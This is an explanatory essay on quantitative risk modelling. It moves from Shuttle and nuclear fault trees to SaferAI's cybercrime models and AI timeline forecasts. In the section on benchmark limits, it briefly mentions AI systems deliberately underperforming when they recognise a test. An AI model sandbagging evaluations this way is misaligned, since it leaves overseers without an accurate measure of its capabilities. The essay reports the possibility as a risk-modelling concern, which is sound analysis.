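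NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a record compatible with the engineers' estimate of the risk but not the managers'. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as the managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report the resulting risk of loss on the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper account relayed by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. With those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did before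 Challenger. NASA may have been lucky, or the estimates may be too high because the model's builders knew which parts had later caused disasters.

Hamlin found that experience alone did little to make the Shuttle safer. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA hadn't dealt with the main dangers. After that, it changed in steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, which unexpectedly caused more debris to hit the orbiter and raised the risk by about 80%.

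To estimate what a careful analyst could have known, Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model. For the time just before Challenger's last flight, the estimated risk was about five times as high with those lessons as without them. If the true risk was 1 in 10, a detailed fault tree would have given about 1 in 50, which is a serious underestimate but far more accurate than the managers' figure.

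### When the calculation may be wrong

A fault tree's answer is correct only if the tree is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this model uncertainty, the chance that the model or argument behind an estimate is itself wrong, with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

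Suppose a report calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the reader's estimate of the risk, and the possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The reader's estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's.

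A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Experts make errors even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

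Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared might create matter or black holes that could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of one such disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in the safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it was, since nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

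*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist involved in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. A model of the physics can give a probability that small, but nobody can be that confident that the model is right.

An obvious objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. The table holds the calculated risk fixed at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

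| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The guess largely determines the answer. Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest part of the formula to estimate and that people have very little idea what value to use for the collider. An accelerator can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. A reader who finds a flaw is left with whatever she believed before she read the argument, and many physicists would already have thought a disaster extremely unlikely.

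*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this kind of objection by pointing out that people can't avoid using rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. That justifies using a guess, but the result is still a guess. The formula is most useful for rejecting false confidence, because anyone who wants to rely on a one-in-a-billion estimate has to explain why a flaw would be so unlikely or so harmless.

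Past reactor accidents give a rough estimate of the accident rate to expect if a safety analysis is flawed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Areva's analysis omits something important, and that the true rate would then be the historical 1 in 5,000 per year. The overall risk would be about 1 in 380,000 per year, four times the company's figure.

A second argument can reduce the chance of error. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments can share an assumption, just as pumps can share a power supply, and then the second argument reduces the chance of error much less.

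### Better at ranking than at totals

Comparisons within a fault tree can remain accurate despite many errors that make its estimate of total risk badly wrong. Suppose an analyst underestimates every component's failure rate by a factor of three. The analyst will still be right that a pump is twice as likely to fail as a valve, but the calculated chance that three independent safeguards all fail will be 27 times too low. This is one reason fault trees have been more useful for finding weak points than for proving that a system is safe. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that the trees have repeatedly exposed weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed, including ways that several common and almost harmless events can combine to cause an accident.

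A ranking still covers only the failures on the list. For several systems, Benjamin and colleagues estimated how far the total risk exceeded the risk from failures that analysts knew about and understood. They inferred the difference for rockets from how failure rates fell with experience.

| System | Total risk as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors when the Reactor Safety Study appeared | 4 to 10 |
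| Space Shuttle before the Challenger accident | 5 |
| Space Shuttle before its 87th flight | 3 |
| Early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 10 |
| Early Atlas rockets | 3 |
| Early Delta rockets | About 1 |

Delta did best because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

Many of the missing causes are human errors, which a tree built from the failure rates of valves and engines doesn't include. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding examined more than 50 aerospace failures and other serious incidents and found that human error was the dominant underlying cause. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in an exponent in its software. The reviewers didn't understand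 the number well enough to catch the mistake, the software tests used default values instead of the real one, and launch staff who noticed something odd didn't pursue it.

An engineer could allow for such omissions by multiplying the calculated risk of a new system by between three and ten. This is crude, but it is based on a record of past omissions. The multiplier is harder to justify for a technology with no close predecessor, since nobody knows whether its analysts have missed as little as Delta's or as much as Soyuz's. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each problem that appeared. Rocket builders could accept repeated failures as a way to learn because most of the early ones destroyed only a rocket and its cargo.

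## Quantitative risk models for harms from AI systems

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that this leaves developers without a blueprint of how the model works. Without a blueprint, or parts such as pumps and valves with known failure rates, an engineer could put little in a fault tree of the model itself. But many feared harms from AI also require people outside the model to take several steps in turn, and analysts can try to estimate the chance of each one.

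AI companies mostly test what a model can do, rather than estimate the risk of harm, and add safeguards once its capabilities pass a set level. Touzet and colleagues call such capabilities sources of risk rather than risks, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how well the victims defend themselves. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't say what those are.

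### A ransomware model in six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the first attempts to quantify AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's data and demand payment.

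The analysts combined every type of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios, then kept a few that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. In the ransomware scenario, a group of about ten people with around $1 million attacks firms of 75 to 250 employees and hopes to get roughly $100,000 from each.

They then split the yearly damage into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attempt must pass several stages and fails if any required stage fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage. With more stages, analysts can more easily match each one to a test of AI. But Murray and colleagues warn in the methodology paper that experts who estimate very narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, and the combined figure may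 describe none of them.

The baseline is the same crime without useful AI. The analysts based it on figures from police, governments and security companies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI, and an expert checked each model. To test these checks, the analysts falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This shows that he noticed large errors, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine figures were right, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses.

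To connect these factors to AI progress, the analysts used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues rejected most of the two dozen or so benchmarks they considered, often because the tests used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers.

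No data connect benchmark scores to the number of successful crimes, so experts had to estimate the uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's success or output from using an AI system. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of ten factors, they considered five test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they gave a best guess and a range for the factor, assuming that task was the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates in each of two rounds under the IDEA protocol.

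The human panel covered only this one scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. Finally, SaferAI combined all the estimates into a distribution of yearly damage.

### How modest uplift multiplies

Because the factors multiply, small increases can add up to a large one. The figures in this table are invented.

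| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 24 |
| Chance of passing stage A | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of passing stage B | 40% | 48% |
| Chance of passing stage C | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of passing stage D | 60% | 72% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **$12 million** | **$43 million** |

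Each factor rises by a fifth, but the total is 3.6 times as high. A test of any single stage would suggest that AI gives criminals only a little help.

Errors in the factors also multiply. If every factor truly increased by 10%, the total would be 1.9 times as large, but at 30% it would be 6.3 times as large. Two experts who think they nearly agree on every factor could therefore differ threefold in their estimates of the damage.

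### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation

SaferAI does the multiplication with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from it to the quantities that depend on it. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, and that a skilled attacker passes each of two stages 90% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. The chance that an attacker passes both stages is then 41%. Multiplying the average pass rates, which are 50% for each stage, would give only 25%, because it treats the stages as independent and ignores the fact that the attackers who pass the first stage are mostly skilled.

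In a network for this example, arrows would run from "skill" to both stages. Once an analyst learns that an attacker has passed the first stage, the network raises the probability that he is skilled from 50% to 90% and the probability that he passes the second stage from 50% to 82%.

SaferAI's networks are simpler. The benchmark score is at the top, and fixing it selects the matching estimates for the factors below. Experts estimate the chance of passing each stage assuming the attacker has passed the one before, which takes the place of a node for skill. In the example, the correct answer for the second stage is 82%, and an expert who answers 50% out of habit would make the attack look much less likely to succeed.

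Monte Carlo simulation converts the experts' uncertainty about each factor into uncertainty about total yearly damage. A computer turns each best guess and range into a probability distribution, then draws one value for every factor and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats the draw and calculation many thousands of times, and the results show how likely each level of damage is, given what the experts believe.

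In each draw, SaferAI takes all the values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose one of two experts expects a 10% rise in each of the seven factors in the table, and the other expects 30%. Drawing from one expert at a time gives totals of 1.9 or 6.3 times the baseline, which average 4.1. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would lower the average to 3.6 and hide most of the disagreement, because only one draw in 64 would match what either expert believes.

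### Results from the nine models

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's help with personalised emails and research on victims. Expected damage rose further when the simulated experts assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

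Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the way these experts stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose the baseline for damage has a low of $0, a most likely value of $10 million and a high of $200 million, which gives an average of $40 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $12 million but narrows the range to between $5 million and $25 million, the average falls to $13 million. AI would then appear to cut the damage by about two-thirds, even though the expert's best guess went up.

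Human and simulated experts can be compared directly only on ransomware attacks on small firms. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times as large. Differences in two quantities are enough to produce such a gap, because multiplying two estimates that are each 70% lower makes the total about 11 times lower.

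The eight scenarios without a human panel may therefore understate the risk, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. But the humans weren't obviously right. One estimated a factor at only a third of its baseline, and another gave identical answers for easy and hard benchmark tasks. The simulated experts were also inconsistent, sometimes predicting less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

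The range of possible damage widened in almost every scenario as AI improved. In the human estimates for ransomware, the average exceeded at least three-quarters of the simulated totals, so much of the expected damage came from a minority of very high totals.

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. Because the factors are multiplied together, the researchers compared logarithms, so a factor that quadruples counts twice as much as one that doubles. No factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would attract the police. All four factors added similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on any one would narrow the range only slightly.

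### Starting from the AI system

SaferAI's method starts from crimes that already happen, which gives it baselines but makes it likely to miss new kinds of harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, an assessor examines the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of society it could affect. She traces paths from these features to harm, and also works backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. The method covers dangers from an AI's incompetence, such as giving bad medical advice, as well as from its skill, such as helping a criminal.

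This breadth makes the estimates less precise, because assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, many of them at least ten times as wide as the one below. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that misuse causes harm. If an assessor can say only that each is between 1% and 10%, the result could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Murray and colleagues also think the method may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The method seems better suited to finding dangers that a list of past crimes would leave out, while SaferAI's seems better suited to comparing defences against a known crime.

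*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, instead uses Bayesian networks to determine when a risk has crossed a level that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Its network has separate nodes for defences, which SaferAI's models lack. But each added node means more probabilities to estimate. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and with so little data in the field, most would have to come from expert judgement.

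### What the benchmarks miss

The largest increase SaferAI reports is for phishing, which has one of the weakest links to a benchmark. Phishing depends on deceiving people, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests deception, so Murray and colleagues had to assume that an AI's skill at technical tasks indicates something about its skill at fraud. Their estimate may still be reasonable, since the simulated experts could draw on other knowledge, but a higher Cybench score would be poor evidence that phishing had become more dangerous.

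Even a relevant benchmark stops being useful once AI systems can solve all of it. In October 2025, the best systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Once a system reaches 100%, the risk model's estimate stops rising, even if later systems are much more capable. SaferAI would then need a harder benchmark and a new round of expert estimates based on it.

Test scores can also be too low, either because the tester doesn't find the best way to use a system or because the system deliberately does worse when it recognises a test. Murray and colleagues point out that either problem would lower the estimates in every risk model at once, much as a common-cause failure disables several safeguards. They expect this possibility to outweigh any other uncertainty once analysts include it.

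### Attackers and defenders adapt

The number of attackers and their chance of success are separate factors in SaferAI's models, but success attracts more attackers. If AI doubles the share of attempts that succeed, and the extra income attracts twice as many groups, the damage quadruples. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposes this kind of modelling, similarly objected that the number of attacks could soar once an attack becomes very profitable, and that asking experts directly about the damage would tell us more than multiplying factors.

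An expert asked directly for the total risk can allow for such effects, but nobody can see whether she did. Organisers could ask for both the total and the factors, and question the experts about any large difference. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) instead divides the risk into only three parts, which makes motive a separate factor: attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage.

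SaferAI leaves out the improvements defenders would make, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster. It also assumes that attackers can use AI without restrictions, because people still get round developers' safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates. In the invented example, AI added $31 million to the yearly damage, but it would add only about $9 million if safeguards kept AI away from 70% of the groups.

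Most current models assume that factors are independent. The workshop report says this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Analysts could add connections between factors, but five factors have ten possible pairwise connections and ten factors have 45. Estimating 45 connections from almost no data could make a model worse, so some workshop participants preferred simpler models.

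### AI incidents as base rates

Records of real incidents could replace some of the experts' guesses, but the incidents documented by September 2026 provide usable base rates for few of the harms in these models. Calculating a base rate requires counts of both the events and the opportunities for them to happen. Databases record some of the events, with a bias towards those that companies or journalists choose to publicise, but they seldom record how many times people used similar AI systems without an incident. Without that count, it is unclear whether ten harmful failures occurred in a thousand uses, which would be alarming, or in a billion, which might not be.

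Common cybercrimes are the easiest of these harms to measure because they happen often enough to count, but it is hard to work out AI's part in them. According to the workshop report, registers of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether attackers used AI, even when other sources confirm it. It is also getting harder to compare crimes committed with and without AI. Once criminals use AI routinely, nobody will be able to observe the same crimes without it, and researchers would have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI.

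A thorough investigation of an accident caused by an AI agent acting on its own can show which safeguards failed and in what order. This helps an analyst build a risk model, but it doesn't show how often the same sequence will occur. Accident rates from one generation of systems may also be a poor guide to the next.

No AI catastrophes have occurred, so analysts have no events to count. Their absence sets an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues note for biological attacks, but after only a few years the limit is weak. Near misses could help if analysts knew how often they become disasters, but experts would again have to estimate that.

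Typical losses can also mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 999 cost $200,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is $1.2 million, six times the typical loss, and a database of a few hundred attacks would probably not include a $1 billion attack. SaferAI's experts face the same problem when they estimate average damage, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

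### Correcting an explicit number

SaferAI's main defence of such uncertain figures is that people can correct a number they can see. Critics can't tell whether a company that says AI "significantly" increases the danger means by 20% or tenfold. If the company publishes a model, a security expert can object that it makes stage B too easy or assumes half as many groups as there are, and anyone can recalculate the total. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares the first AI risk models to the Reactor Safety Study, whose estimates were also imperfect but gave later analysts something to improve. But one of that study's serious omissions became known only after the Three Mile Island accident.

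It is easier to correct a model by argument than by comparing its predictions with outcomes. Murray and colleagues say that analysts should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears. But *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds the data too incomplete to detect gradual increases due to AI. Even if total damage stayed flat, better defences could have offset a real increase in attackers' abilities. SaferAI hopes to get clearer evidence by publishing predictions before controlled studies of people using AI, which could test individual stages.

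Workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but still rank the same defence as the most useful. That may be enough for a security team, but a regulator who wants proof that the risk is below a limit needs much more. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so even if every figure in them were right, their sum would be a lower bound.

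## Models of AI timelines and of catastrophe from AI

SaferAI could base its models on crimes that already happen, but there are no earlier cases of transformative AI arriving or causing a catastrophe. Forecasters usually estimate an arrival date by extrapolating a measurable quantity, such as computing power, to a level at which they think the technology would exist. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, they divide the path to it into steps and give each step a probability. The two kinds of model are connected because AI that arrives sooner has more time to cause a catastrophe by any given date.

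### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how many operations transformative AI would need by comparing it with several biological "anchors". One kind of anchor used the computing capacity of a human brain. Another used the total computation in animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra then weighted the anchors and combined them.

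Cotra then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast developers would increase their spending, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth of "effective compute". Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the requirement, and her median date for this was about 2050.

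In a simplified version with constant growth, the arrival date is more sensitive to the growth rate than to the compute requirement. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations with the methods of 2020, a trillion times as many as GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers meet that requirement in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they meet it in 2032. An error of a factor of ten in the requirement moves either date by less than two years.

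Of those two growth rates, one is roughly what forecasters expected and the other is roughly what happened. Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs, and those of a 2023 extension by Tom Davidson, with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close to the actual figures for spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Correcting that one input would raise the growth rate in the simplified version from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold and bring the date forward to 2033. When Crox put all of Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

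Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She reduced this figure because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Later researchers found that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where little is left to improve.

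Cotra also used single values for some of the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this made the model overconfident. If she had used a range of values for algorithmic progress, the model would have given early dates more weight. Instead, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

Some of the anchors may have been arbitrary too. Cotra judged how efficient algorithms were relative to the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* points out that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they become more than a billion times as efficient in 20 years, so the same estimate can't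 be right for both dates.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These figures imply a hazard rate of 4.4% a year from 2030 to 2036, 6.3% from 2036 to 2040 and only 2.2% in the 2040s. A drop of two-thirds seems steep, though the rate could fall if spending stops growing or if the absence of transformative AI by 2040 suggests that more computation isn't enough.

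Critics can check Cotra's growth rates against six years of data, but they cannot check her estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI, because nobody has built it. Astral Codex Ten calls her date about twenty years too late based on what informed people now expect, and those people could also be wrong.

### Task horizons and the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a model that extrapolates AI capabilities to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version of the model relied on METR's measurements of time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a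 skilled person.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much a forecast's inputs can change in three months. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

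In the basic calculation, the wait is the number of doublings still needed, log₂(required horizon / current horizon), multiplied by the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% reliability in April 2026, close to METR's best measurement that spring, and counts 2,000 working hours in a year. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

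| Doubling time | Required horizon | Arrival if the doubling time is constant | Arrival if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | 3 years | December 2029 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | 1 year | September 2031 | December 2029 |
| 7 months | 3 years | August 2032 | April 2030 |

With a constant doubling time, tripling the required horizon delays arrival by six to eleven months, because a tripling is only 1.6 doublings. Slowing the doubling time from four months to seven delays arrival by more than two years. The arrival date therefore depends more on the growth rate than on the target, as it does with biological anchors.

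Forecasts also depend heavily on whether time-horizon doublings speed up, which a few years of data can't settle. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that the one controlling this acceleration could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons in this way.

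The horizon depends heavily on the task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but whose results are easy to check and which need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the horizon on the same tasks would be more like hours or days. Someone who measured the horizon on tasks like these could therefore wrongly conclude that AI already had the horizon an automated coder needs.

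### The dispute over the 2025 curve

An earlier version of the model supported *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in April 2025. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model's curve fitting. He mainly objected to the assumption that doublings speed up.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon at that point. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date, so AI that could manage only one-minute tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as AI that could manage week-long ones. Titotal argued that the modellers had little evidence for such a curve and that it fitted the earlier data badly.

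Lifland accepted some of the corrections and in July 2025 moved his median date for AI that matches top experts from 2031 to 2033. But he and his colleagues still thought the doublings might speed up. They argued that a person who can do a one-year project needs few new skills to do a two-year project, so later doublings may be easier. They also expected AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. These are sensible reasons to consider accelerating growth, but they don't show that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%.

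The project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mostly because the modellers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Within a year they had evidence that they had lowered their estimate of this speedup too far.

### From coding speed to research speed

By August 2026 the modellers themselves said that time horizons had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their simple version assumes that the excess, meaning the speed-up multiple minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess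 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The current speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times. With the other inputs unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and a speed-up of four gives September 2027.

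The three modellers combined this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one that extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. They then adjusted the results using their own judgement.

| Forecast in August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
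| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him similar dates, but he had chosen the inputs for all of them, so they could share his assumptions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the modellers may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple model before choosing some of his inputs. Lifland also made his final forecast later than the model's, to allow for mistakes in it. Halstead in effect made a similar rough allowance by cutting the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

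Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines came from intuition. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, the biggest difference outside the model's inputs is that recent progress in coding makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland expects a later date.

After the automated coder, progress in the model depends on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers find better algorithms, these produce better AI, and the better AI speeds up research again. Faster coding alone has a limited effect, because researchers must also wait for experiments to run and choose which ones are worth running, a skill the modellers call "research taste". If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding makes the project only twice as fast. Once AI has enough research taste, a company could rely on AI researchers alone and would gain nothing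 by replacing them with the best human team. The project calls this milestone the superhuman AI researcher.

### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

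Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. (The median LEAP expert puts general AI, on a different definition, around 2050.)

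The August model failed a test within three months. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the earliest dates, it had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at less than 4%. The modellers responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a 1.2-times acceleration in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

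Filtering the simulations is reasonable if METR's figure is right and the model is sound apart from its inputs. But a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model or the figure. Suppose a reader trusted the August model and gave an acceleration this large a 4% chance. She thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should think the acceleration is 25% likely to be real. The modellers had other evidence, including Anthropic's own figures on automation, and good reason to trust their August model less than this reader does, but they still changed their view a lot in response to one report.

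Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the evidence could have helped competitors speed up their research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion using data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Both sets of evidence may be accurate, since they come from different companies. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Naam thinks tasks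 of that kind make AI look more capable than it is.

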